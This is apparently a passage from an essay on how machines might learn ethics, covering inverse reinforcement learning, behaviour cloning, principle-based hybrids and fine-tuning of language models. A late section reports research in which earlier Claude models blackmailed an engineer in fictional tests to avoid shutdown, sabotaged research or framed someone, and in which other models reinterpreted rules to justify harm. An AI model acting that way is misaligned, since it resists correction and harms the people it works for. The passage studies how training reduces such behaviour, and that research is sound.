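Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use Singer's version to argue that machines cannot get their ethics from learning alone. They point out that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or defensible ethical principles, and that we learn about them in different ways. Watching people is a reasonable way to learn their preferences, but it does not show that those preferences are defensible. The paper cites the proposal by Russell and his colleagues to use IRL as an example of learning preferences this way.

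Bad data is the most obvious danger. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from people on Twitter, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones until Microsoft shut it down. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), an earlier paper by the same authors, adds the case of Amazon, which abandoned a system for screening job applications because it had learned from mostly male data to favour men.

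Even decent people do wrong, often without noticing, so a system that learns only from them can still learn to do wrong. Researchers use the term "bounded ethicality" to describe how unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. For example, a manager who believes in equal treatment may rate a candidate lower because of an unconscious association with race or gender. Kim and colleagues also list favouring one's own group, judging in one's own interest and overlooking misconduct as examples.

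Such lapses are an especially serious problem for maximum-entropy IRL because they are systematic, and the method allows only for random mistakes. If a hundred well-meaning managers share the same bias, the algorithm will infer a reward for acting on it, and more data will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

Designers could turn to ethicists instead. Michael and Susan Anderson built a system that learned general principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. But Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant factors swayed professional philosophers' moral judgments as much as other people's.

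Somebody therefore has to decide which examples are fit to learn from, and Kim and colleagues argue that a learned system cannot do this for itself. Suppose the hospital trained a second system to remove footage of bad conduct. That system would have learned what counts as bad from other examples, which someone would also have to check. Checking a machine's training data against principles it learned from that data would be circular. Kim and colleagues conclude that designers need principles whose justification does not depend on the data.

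The circularity is real, but escaping it does not require a finished ethical theory. A designer who excludes footage of a nurse stealing drugs relies on the conviction that stealing from patients is wrong, and may be much surer of that than of any theory about why it is wrong.

### Why inferring a reward does not avoid the objection

Defenders of IRL can answer part of this objection, because a machine that pursues what people value need not repeat what they do. If a manager's prejudice conflicts with the manager's own values, a machine that correctly inferred those values would treat the candidates equally. In principle this is an advantage over imitation, but it requires the machine to distinguish people's values from their lapses by observing their behaviour.

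IRL does not help when people sincerely hold bad values, for example if staff avoid a patient's door because they look down on the patient. It could then do more damage than imitation. A robot that copied the staff's left turn would avoid the door in one corridor, but a robot that inferred a penalty for passing such patients' doors would avoid them on every ward. An engineer might notice the penalty and delete it, but the reason for deleting it would have to come from outside the footage.

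Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the same objection to IRL, to cooperative games between humans and machines, and to training language models on people's ratings. When someone chooses one option over another, the choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine. Spizzirri says that no amount of further behaviour could resolve this ambiguity. This goes too far, because whims and misunderstandings are facts about people, and watching people choose again or asking them questions could often reveal them. But such evidence cannot show whether a deep commitment is good.

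A learner can be designed to assume that people have a reward function and to estimate it from their behaviour, but Spizzirri argues that this assumption is itself a normative commitment, presented as a modelling choice. In the corridor example, the designers chose to add extra steps and disturbances to patients into a single total, so they had decided before seeing any footage that enough extra steps could justify disturbing a patient.

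Explicit norms do not remove the difficulty either. Kim and colleagues largely agree with Arnold and colleagues, who want explicit rules to constrain what a machine learns through IRL, but they ask what the machine is still learning within those constraints. If it is learning more ethical norms, it is again deriving them from behaviour, and if it is learning only facts, those facts alone do not establish what ought to be done.

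### Testing an ambulance's siren

The hybrid that Kim and colleagues propose divides the work. Principles determine what would have to be true for an action to be ethical, and observation settles only whether it is true. The procedure has four steps:

1. State an "action plan", which is an action together with the reasons that are meant to justify it.
2. Apply an ethical principle to the plan to derive a "test proposition".
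3. Use surveys, observation or machine learning to find out whether the test proposition is true.
4. Reject the plan if it is false.

On this view, an ethical plan must satisfy three principles, and possibly others. The generalisation principle requires that the agent could rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons might act the same way, with those reasons still applying. The utility principle requires that no other ethical option would do more good overall. The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must regard as incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent.

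One of their examples is an ambulance whose plan is to use its siren and lights whenever they will get it to its destination sooner. Let C(a) mean that the siren would save time for agent a, and A(a) that a uses it. The generalisation principle then yields the test proposition

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

Here ⇒ₓ means that agent x takes the reason on the left to justify the action on the right, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". For the plan to be ethical, it must be reasonable to believe that the siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip where it helped, emergency or not. Other drivers might soon ignore the siren, in which case it would save no time and the reason for using it would disappear. Whether drivers would ignore it is a question of fact that researchers could investigate. If drivers would,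 the plan is unethical. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass.

Suppose every ambulance driver in the recordings uses the siren to get to lunch. A cloned policy would do the same. IRL might infer that the drivers care about arriving early, and use the siren for other errands too. The hybrid would reject using the siren this way, no matter how many drivers did it. The recordings would still be useful, because they might show how other motorists react to a siren.

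The method is harder to apply in the corridor. Everyone could follow a plan of passing the sleeping patient's door to save steps, since the short route stays short however many people take it. The autonomy principle does not forbid the plan either, unless the robot is certain to wake the patient. The decision therefore depends on the utility principle, which requires comparing the steps saved with the risk to the patient's sleep. The door's weight of −4.2, learned from the staff's behaviour, represented that comparison. But Kim and colleagues define utility as what an agent is rationally committed to valuing, so they could not simply adopt that figure. They acknowledge that generating the test automatically is harder for this principle than for the others.

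Whether a plan passes the generalisation test also depends on how the designer states the reasons for it, because almost any plan could pass if the designer added a condition that applies to only one ambulance. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent really takes to justify the action. For a driverless ambulance, they treat the software's designer as the agent, so the designer must state those reasons honestly. The part of the system that makes ethical decisions must also consist of if-then rules, because the tests apply to plans and a neural network contains no explicitly stated plans.

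### Imitating the majority

In *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?*, Génova and colleagues (2023) criticise the Moral Machine, the survey about unavoidable car accidents. They compare it to a program that marks school essays. Expert teachers say which of two essays is better, and the program adjusts the coefficients of a formula until its rankings agree with most of theirs. Nobody has to define literary quality. The same technique, applied to pairs of courses of action, produces a formula for ethics without anyone having defined what is right.

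The formula's only justification is that it matches the answers of the people surveyed. If most of them are prejudiced, the formula will reproduce their prejudice, and its designers will call that a fault. Génova and colleagues take this to show that the designers already believe something can be wrong even if most people approve of it. Similarly, they argue that designers who leave sadists out of the survey have applied a moral standard before collecting any answers. They also say people would be outraged if a government told schools to teach children to imitate the majority. In their view, one act is better than another because it is more reasonable and shows more good will, and the number of people who do it is irrelevant.

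Majorities have often been wrong. Kim and colleagues mention Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. They also identify the moral assumption researchers make when they turn the Moral Machine's answers into a decision. One group used an election method that awards points to each option according to people's preferences. Concluding that the winning option is right requires a further premise, that the option with the most points is right. The argument is valid with that premise, but the premise is doubtful.

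The point about sadists has limited force, because designers may know enough about ethics to exclude sadists and still have much to learn from everyone else. Scientists likewise discard readings from a broken thermometer because they already know something about temperature, and they still learn from the remaining readings. The complaint about majorities applies to IRL only where the algorithm pools many people's behaviour, as it did with the groups in the onion game. An algorithm that learns from one person reproduces that person's values, which may be better or worse than average.

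Génova and colleagues would not accept the hybrid. They think programmed ethics fails too, because somebody has to choose the rules and resolve conflicts between them, and because being a good person involves more than following a code. They also object to treating a person as a list of numbers, which is how every system in the corridor example represents the patient. They may be right about what a good life requires, but a hospital that uses a linen robot still has to give it some way of choosing a route, and Génova and colleagues grant that it matters whether robots do the right thing.

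### Right, good, fitting and supported by reasons

After designers decide whose behaviour to learn from, they must still decide what the inferred numbers mean. To address this, Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, which studies what normative claims have in common across morality, self-interest and other areas. They distinguish four kinds of judgment, using the example of someone who could buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. The table applies their analysis to that choice.

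| Judgment | Example | What it would require of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Donating is the right thing to do | A reward function for morality; an action is right if it belongs to the policy that maximises that function |
| Good or bad | Donating is better than buying the ticket | A moral reward for each action, positive for good and negative for bad |
| Fitting or unfitting | Donating because people are dying is a fitting response | The same as for rightness |
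| A reason for or against | That people are dying is a reason to donate | A positive or negative reward, ideally separate for each kind of reason |

Rewards come in degrees, but an action is either right or wrong, so no single reward can represent rightness. The weight of −4.2 could mean that passing the door is fairly bad, or that there is a fairly strong reason against it, but not that passing is wrong. Representing wrongness would require a separate reward function for morality, and the Pac-Man experiment showed that demonstrations alone do not supply one.

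A single number also hides conflicts between reasons. If you break a promise to have dinner with a friend because you are saving a drowning child, you do the right thing, but the promise was still a reason to go, which is why you might apologise. A system with one total score keeps no record of the promise. Using several reward functions would help. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss one such design, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which ranks its values in a fixed order. They object that most philosophers think the relative importance of reasons changes with the situation.

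They are perhaps too quick to say that an action is fitting if it belongs to the best policy. By their own account, someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes has not responded fittingly, even though the charity receives the same money. The door's weight doesn't reflect the staff's reasons either, since it would be −4.2 whether they were being considerate or shunning the patient. A reward could be used to distinguish fitting from unfitting responses only if it recorded why the door matters.

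### Treating behaviour as evidence

Singer's proof covers only deductive arguments, and people rely on other kinds all the time. Chemists melt a sample of bismuth and conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, although the sample does not logically guarantee this. *What kind of is-ought gap is there* (Magnus and Mandle, 2014) argues that people can reason from facts to duties in much the same way. If Nate is about to step into a pit without noticing, people can normally conclude that a bystander ought to warn him.

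A philosopher could preserve the gap between "is" and "ought" by adding the premise "you should warn people who are about to fall into pits". Or the bystander could infer the duty directly from the fact by an unwritten rule of inference, in which case there is no gap. Both versions justify the same conclusion with the same risk of error, so Magnus and Mandle think that whether to insist on the gap is a practical choice.

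Designers who have a robot act on a reward inferred from the staff's behaviour are using a rule of this second kind. They go from "the staff value this" to "the robot should pursue it" without stating a connecting premise. Whether that is a mistake depends on the case. Chemists generalise from one sample of bismuth but not from one sample of wax, because wax varies in composition. Similarly, nurses' treatment of sleeping patients may be good evidence of what is considerate, while a company's hiring records may be poor evidence of who deserves a job. Magnus and Mandle suggest that where people disagree, it can be worth writing the rule out as a premise so that everyone can examine it.

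Kim and colleagues accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but ask what facts could justify it. In their earlier paper, they add that the premise is self-defeating, because people observe one another cheating and do not want machines, or each other, to have all the values they observe. This is a good reply to anyone who wants machines to copy everything. It is much weaker against a limited premise, such as the premise that experienced nurses are usually considerate to sleeping patients. The generalisation principle also fails the demand for justifying facts, since by their own argument no facts alone could establish it. They would say that the principle follows from what it means to act for a reason.

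### Testing and choosing principles

Principles depend partly on people's judgments about cases. Consider a nurse who has lunch at eleven because the canteen is empty then. If everyone with that reason ate at eleven, the canteen would be full, so the plan as stated fails the generalisation test. Yet hardly anyone would call the early lunch unethical. A defender of the principle would say that the nurse's real plan is to eat whenever the canteen is quiet, which everyone could do by spreading out. That may be the better description, but we prefer it partly because we already know the lunch is harmless.

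The philosopher W. D. Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are "the data of ethics", much as observations are the data of science. Kim and colleagues quote this and reject it, arguing that intuitions are inconsistent and respond to irrelevant details. But scientific observations also contain errors, and scientists correct them by comparing them with other observations and with theory. If ethics works similarly, judgments about cases can count against a principle even though none of them is beyond doubt. This supports systems that learn from people's judgments more than it supports IRL, which learns from their behaviour, since someone who hurries past the patient's door may readily agree afterwards that it was wrong.

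Somebody also has to choose the principles. Kim and colleagues briefly explain why they find their three principles reasonable, but say they do not try to defend them. Another team might start from different principles and reach different verdicts. Written principles can also conflict. Spizzirri notes that telling a language model to be helpful and harmless gives it conflicting aims without resolving the conflict. The hybrid partly resolves such conflicts by choosing the most useful action only from those that pass the other two tests. That order of priority is itself an ethical choice, though a hospital could at least read it and object.

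### Following local norms

A guest who takes off their shoes at the door does not need to know why the household wants this. A linen robot may likewise need only to respect the ward's customs, and then most of its task is to learn them. Researchers who build systems that follow norms often work this way. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, they typically stipulate that a given set of norms is moral or reflects human values, and then call behaviour moral if it complies. This defines success clearly but leaves open whether the norms deserve to be followed.

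A large part of the reason to follow many customs is that other people follow them. Kim and colleagues give the example of joining a busy road from a side street. In some places drivers expect others to push in and make room for them, but elsewhere pushing in could cause a crash. The utility principle is the same everywhere, but it requires different driving because local expectations differ. A machine that learned those expectations from traffic would have the facts it needed to apply the principle.

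Shunning a patient, by contrast, does not become kinder when everyone on the ward does it. A robot that follows local norms therefore needs a way to tell the two kinds of norm apart, or someone has to choose where it learns. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because the people around it had them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method on a crowded New York street would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled everyone in its way.

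## The view that ethics is learned from good examples

Some philosophers and engineers think a machine could learn ethics much as children do, by copying people, provided that somebody chooses good people for it to copy. On this view, copying is a normal first step towards good character. Children pick up much of their conduct from the people around them long before they could follow an argument about it, so parents worry about the company their children keep. The wheelchair's designers should worry about which pedestrians it watches for much the same reason.

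### Practice and admiration

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that people acquire moral virtues by exercising them. Builders learn by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and in the same way "we become just by doing just acts". But playing the lyre also produces bad lyre players, so learners need a teacher, and Aristotle thought that the habits people form in early youth make all the difference. He also doubted that anyone could reduce good conduct to exact rules. People have to judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

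This is a strong reason to learn from examples. If nobody can say in advance exactly when a nurse should wake a patient, any written principle will leave out part of what good nurses know. Recordings of good nurses at least show how they acted on that knowledge in many cases.

Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, bases a moral theory on people worth learning from. She holds that people do most of their moral learning by imitation, and that they recognise moral exemplars through admiration, as long as the admiration survives reflection. She compares the term "good person" with "gold". For thousands of years people referred to gold by pointing at samples, without knowing what made it different from other metals. We can likewise point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi, define a good person as someone like that, and investigate later what such people have in common.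 A right act is then one that an admirable person would judge the balance of reasons to favour.

The theory appeals to designers because they can collect data without first defining goodness, as long as people agree on whom to record. It also answers the complaint about imitating the majority, because a hospital could record the two nurses whom everyone admires for their way with patients and ignore the other forty. Choosing those two is a moral judgement, and the is-ought objection implies that no footage can justify it. But people make such judgements with some confidence whenever they choose a babysitter or a mentor.

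However, people can admire the wrong examples, because what they admire varies with time and place. Hospital staff who looked down on certain patients might admire the nurse who was best at avoiding them. Zagzebski thinks we can be mistaken about particular exemplars but not about most of them, because "good person" means someone like the people we point to. She adds that a group who regularly pointed to brutal and greedy people would mean something else by "good". Even if she is right about what the word means, a robot that learned from that group's heroes would still be brutal.

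Even a real exemplar can be the wrong person to copy. An experienced nurse may silence an alarm after one glance because she can see that a sensor has slipped, but a student who copied her would be reckless. Zagzebski therefore advises learners to acquire an exemplar's traits before copying particular acts. She suggests starting with people who are better than the learner, but not so much better that the learner cannot see how to become like them. Grigoletto (2018) distinguishes two ways of following an exemplar, inference and strict emulation, and argues that emulating heroes and saints creates problems for ordinary people. Exemplarism supports imitation in the wide sense more than cloning. It does not straightforwardly support IRL either, because a trait such as kindness includes motives and habits of attention as well as a ranking of outcomes.

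### Exemplars for machines

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Nicolas Berberich and Klaus Diepold argue that Aristotle's ethics suits machine learning better than rival ethical theories do, because it gives experience a central place. Designers cannot program in practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation requires, so a machine would have to learn it. In one of their examples, an elderly woman boards a full bus. It is easy to decide that someone should offer her a seat, but harder to notice that the situation calls for a decision. They think a machine could learn to notice this from examples, much as vision systems learn what is worth looking at from records of where people look.

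One proposal is that a machine could learn what to value from three sources: other people's reactions, reflection on its own past actions, and observation of exemplars. Children have all three. A parent who shows a child how to share will also praise the child for sharing, and perhaps ask how the other child felt. Aristotle thought a good upbringing taught people to take pleasure in the right things and be pained by the wrong ones. A policy trained by behavioural cloning gets only demonstrations, so children growing up decent is weak evidence that demonstrations would be enough for a machine. Philosophers also disagree about how much of people's moral development imitation explains. *Rethinking emulation* argues that Zagzebski's account does not adequately explain how character develops from infancy to maturity.

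Berberich and Diepold consider using famous historical exemplars, drawn from Plutarch's biographies or religious texts, with each culture choosing its own models, perhaps democratically. They accept that these records are probably too small and too remote from modern life, so they would record volunteers instead, though the recordings would be only as good as the volunteers. They expect people to behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded. That may well be true, and this bias would improve the data.

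Emergencies are harder to cover because a machine might go years without observing one, and staging them would either put people at risk or remove the danger that makes them realistic. Berberich and Diepold think realistic simulations may be the best option. They also concede that a machine with learned virtues would have difficulty giving reasons for its actions, because it could only point to the experience that formed its habits.

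### Doing just acts and being just

Aristotle saw a difficulty with learning virtue by practice. If people become just by doing just acts, it seems they must already be just to do them. He replied that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or at another person's suggestion, without knowing grammar. To act as a just person does, people must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. A robot that has copied the nurses' left turn meets at most the third condition, and only in the sense that its behaviour stays fixed until someone updates its software.

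For a linen robot this may not matter much. Aristotle thought that in a craft it is enough if the product is good, and the patient sleeps equally well whatever the robot's reasons. But reasons affect conduct when circumstances change. Someone who goes around the door for the patient's sake will stop when the patient goes home, while someone who does it out of habit will continue. New situations can therefore indirectly test whether a learner has picked up more than the act. Despite his caveat, Aristotle still thought practice was necessary, because without doing just acts nobody would have even a prospect of becoming good.

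### Learning from ordinary people

Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin do without exemplars in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people happen to be doing at the time, so recordings of ordinary people should be good enough. The designer of a shopping robot would then specify only the shopping. The robot would learn to help a lost child from footage of people wandering around a shopping district, which is easier to collect than the expert demonstrations of shopping that IRL would need. Their method, ethics shaping, has four steps:

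1. Count how often people took each action in each situation.
2. Use the counts to estimate a "human policy".
3. Compare this with the agent's own policy as it learns its task.
4. Add a bonus or penalty to the task reward where the two policies differ and the human choice is clear.

The second step treats each recorded action as a vote on which action is best in that situation. A number C, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95, represents how far to trust each vote. Their formula implies that the odds between any two actions a and b are

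Pr_H(a) / Pr_H(b) = (C / (1 − C))^(nₐ − n_b) = 19^(nₐ − n_b),

where nₐ and n_b are the numbers of people who took each action.

In the fourth step, the agent receives a penalty of cₙ × D for an action that it takes more often than people do, if the human probability of that action is below a threshold close to zero. It receives a bonus of cₚ × D for an action that it takes less often than people do, if the human probability is above a high threshold. Otherwise its reward does not change. The designers choose cₙ and cₚ, and D measures how far the agent's policy, Pr_Q, is from the human one:

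D = Σ Pr_Q(a) log( Pr_Q(a) / Pr_H(a) ).

The agent therefore pursues its own goal by ordinary reinforcement learning and follows people only where their behaviour points clearly one way.

Wu and Lin tested this in three simulations. In "Grab a Milk", a robot crosses a grid of 100 squares that contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. The task reward is 20 points for reaching the milk and minus one for every other move, regardless of what happens to the babies. The simulated people wandered at random, but with 95% probability they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more, without learning significantly more slowly. Although it learned partly by copying the simulated people, it comforted more babies than they did, because it could plan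 a route past several babies while they reacted only to those nearby.

The other two simulations involved driving. In the first, the agent hit far fewer injured cats without a significant increase in collisions. In the second, it rescued more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, though this slightly reduced its task reward. The car rescued people by driving through their position, the same movement that hit cats in the first simulation. The agent learned the difference from the human data.

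But that data came from simulated people whose rules Wu and Lin wrote, so their premise that most behaviour is ethical was true by design.

### When most people walk past

The method learns about each situation separately, so it could fail even if most behaviour were ethical. It would work only if most people acted well in every kind of situation, including rare ones.

Suppose a man has collapsed on a busy pavement and passers-by assume he is drunk. A camera records ten people, of whom nine walk past and one stops to help. A delivery robot that is still learning stops half the time. According to the formula, the human odds in favour of walking past are 19⁸ to 1, or about 17 billion to 1. Ethics shaping therefore gives the robot a penalty for stopping and a bonus for walking past, which would train it not to help. If cₙ and cₚ are both 1, D is about 11, so the robot loses about 11 points when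 it stops and gains about 11 when it doesn't. A robot that copied how often the passers-by stopped would still help one time in ten.

The example also shows how little agreement the method needs. The odds depend on the difference between the two counts, not their proportions, so if 501 people do one thing and 499 do another, the odds are 361 to 1. Most observers would call that an even split, but the method would treat it as a clear signal. Wu and Lin ask for data from people with varied goals to minimise biases unrelated to ethics, but with odds this steep, even chance differences would matter. Using proportions would fix this fault, though the method would still favour walking past the man on the pavement if 99 people in 100 did so.

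People also agree about many things that have nothing to do with ethics. Hardly anyone walks backwards through a shopping district, so a robot that did so would receive the same kind of penalty as one that pushed into a queue.

### Language models that copy good answers

Developers of language models already use moral imitation every day. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts and good responses, and adjust the model to make those responses as probable as possible. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity that training minimises as

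−E[ log π(y | x) ],

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the model. This is behaviour cloning, with the same log loss that gave the linen robot its nine left turns in ten. The situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith hope for a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" and generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Aristotle would have recognised these terms. Askell and Carlsmith also report that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the person asking, might come to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs in general. Aristotle likewise thought that repeated acts form a person's character.

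*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's own account of what such training achieved. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. They then tried examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, and others in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

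| Examples used for fine-tuning | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |

Examples of the right act made little difference, even though they closely resembled the tests. Advice examples resembled the tests much less, yet they worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that what a model learns by imitation can carry over to new situations when the examples include reasons.

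This is weaker evidence that the model acts for those reasons. The examples explained their reasons to the user, and a model can copy explanations as well as acts. In related experiments, Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. It is also uncertain whether the reasons made the difference. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%, although the unrevised answers were also advice about dilemmas. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

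Claude wrote these examples itself. This removes the shortage that worried Berberich and Diepold, because a model can produce as many modern dilemmas as its developers want. But the model is then learning from an earlier version of itself, whose answers are good only if the constitution is good and Claude has applied it well, so Anthropic's method combines examples with written principles.

Anthropic also trains models on stories. Zagzebski considers narratives the main means of moral education, partly because they engage people's motives better than abstract theories do. Anthropic's stories portray AI systems that behave well, and the narration explains why they act as they do. In one experiment, training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not include the dilemmas used in the tests,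 and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

### What a model takes from its examples

Models can learn different values from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, just as the staff's detour was consistent with both kindness and contempt.

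Li and colleagues then used the method on misbehaviour like Claude's. They trained two other models on documents explaining the principles they wanted and then on examples of good answers. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on examples that included reasoning, but not on the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. But with many more examples, the second model did about equally well without the documents. Explanations also made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to justify harm, a fault that resembles norm avoidance. One model did this in 20% of cases after training on bare rules, in 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and in 2% when they explained the reasons for the rules.

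Examples teach a model values even when nobody chose them for that purpose. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on two popular collections of instructions and responses, and tracked the positions the models expressed on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. One collection came from real conversations with an older chatbot that tended to give neutral answers. Training on it raised a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on the other collection made the same model more likely to support immigration. Later training on people's preferences between responses usually changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values.

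The mixture of views in the examples also affects what a model learns. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as supporters of different political parties, disagreed. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority group even more heavily than the examples did. On other questions they leaned the same way, but less strongly. Copying can therefore push a modest majority closer to unanimity, which helps if most of the examples are good and does harm if most are bad. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration, and further fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers could remove a model's preference for one group.

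Liu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the biased models on tasks that included no explicit questions of opinion, and the smaller models still acquired the same preferences. This finding bears directly on using a model as an exemplar, although the study measured opinions rather than conduct.

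## Whether an inferred reward carries further than copied behaviour

Language models can apply what they copy to new situations when their examples include reasons. Many roboticists still expect an inferred reward to generalise better than copied behaviour, as Gammelli and colleagues do in their example of turning at an intersection. This expectation is the main technical reason for preferring IRL, and there are two arguments for it. First, a copied policy may go wrong even in the surroundings where people recorded the demonstrations, because its small errors build up. Second, a reward may still be a good guide after those surroundings change.

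### How small errors build up

A copied policy learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered. If the linen robot takes one wrong turn, it may enter a service corridor that no nurse used during the recordings. It then has no relevant examples, so it is likely to make another mistake. A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because a wrong label does not change the next photograph.

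Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the average rate at which the copy would choose differently from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator meets. If no step can cost more than 1, then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is also the highest total cost any policy could have, so the bound guarantees nothing. If each error affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be about 1.

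A policy with a 1% error rate can get every step wrong, because the rate is an average over the whole trip. Suppose a robot always errs on the first of 100 steps but would have been right on the other 99 had it stayed on course. Its error rate is 1%, but if it can never get back on course, it gets all 100 steps wrong. Other patterns of error do less damage.

| What happens after a slip | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
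|---|---|
| The robot is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| The robot stays off course until another slip happens to put it right | 29 |
| The robot never gets back, and a slip is equally likely at every step | 37 |
| The robot never gets back, and it always slips on the first step | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula by Kääriäinen, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* as an example of such growth. In their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the copy acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The copy then trains on these answers together with all the earlier data, and the process repeats. With DAgger, the extra loss grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes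 over immediately afterwards.

For a wrong turn, u is small, because a nurse would walk back. It is larger if the robot wakes the patient, since no nurse can undo that. DAgger therefore helps least with irreversible mistakes, which include many of the morally serious ones.

### When the penalty disappears

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many recorded trips a copy needs in order to do well. They found that a copy trained with the log loss falls short of the demonstrator's total reward by at most

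8R log(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward for a trip, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of recorded trips, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the trip does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies and a 5% chance of failure, about 8,500 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R, whether a trip takes 100 steps or 10,000.

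The proof uses whole trips instead of single steps. The copy and the demonstrator follow the same path until the copy first departs from what the demonstrator would do. The chance of any departure during a trip is therefore the same whether we measure it along the demonstrator's paths or the copy's, so we can make it small using only the recordings. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most R. If the agent earns reward at every step, R and the possible loss grow in proportion to the length of the trip, not to its square.

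This result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, and that the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the task. The last assumption usually fails if the learner needs a separate rule for every step. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to copy other networks. Copies that controlled a simulated walking figure or played the Atari game *Beamrider* did not get noticeably worse as the task got longer. Copies that had to close a series of brackets in the right order did get worse, apparently because longer series require a more complex policy.

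Human demonstrators often break these assumptions. Staff who go around the patient's door 9 times in 10, for example, are inconsistent. When the demonstrator varies and every step earns reward, the number of recordings required can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues proved that no imitation algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can question the demonstrator.

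People also act on information that a robot lacks. A nurse may pass the door because she can hear that the patient is awake, but a robot with only a camera cannot base its choice on that sound. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that errors grew strongly with task length when the learner could see only part of the situation. It suggests that such a mismatch between expert and learner may be a more basic cause of this growth than a shortage of data.

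Lapses are an even bigger problem if the copy is meant to act as the demonstrator would without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, proved that the number of recordings needed can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the demonstrator lapses on 10% of steps, a task of 100 steps multiplies the number by about 46,000. Only about 1 recording in 38,000 would be free of lapses, so very few show what to do late in a task that has gone well. Asking the same fallible demonstrator what to do in situations the copy reaches avoids the exponential growth.

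### Whether IRL avoids compounding errors

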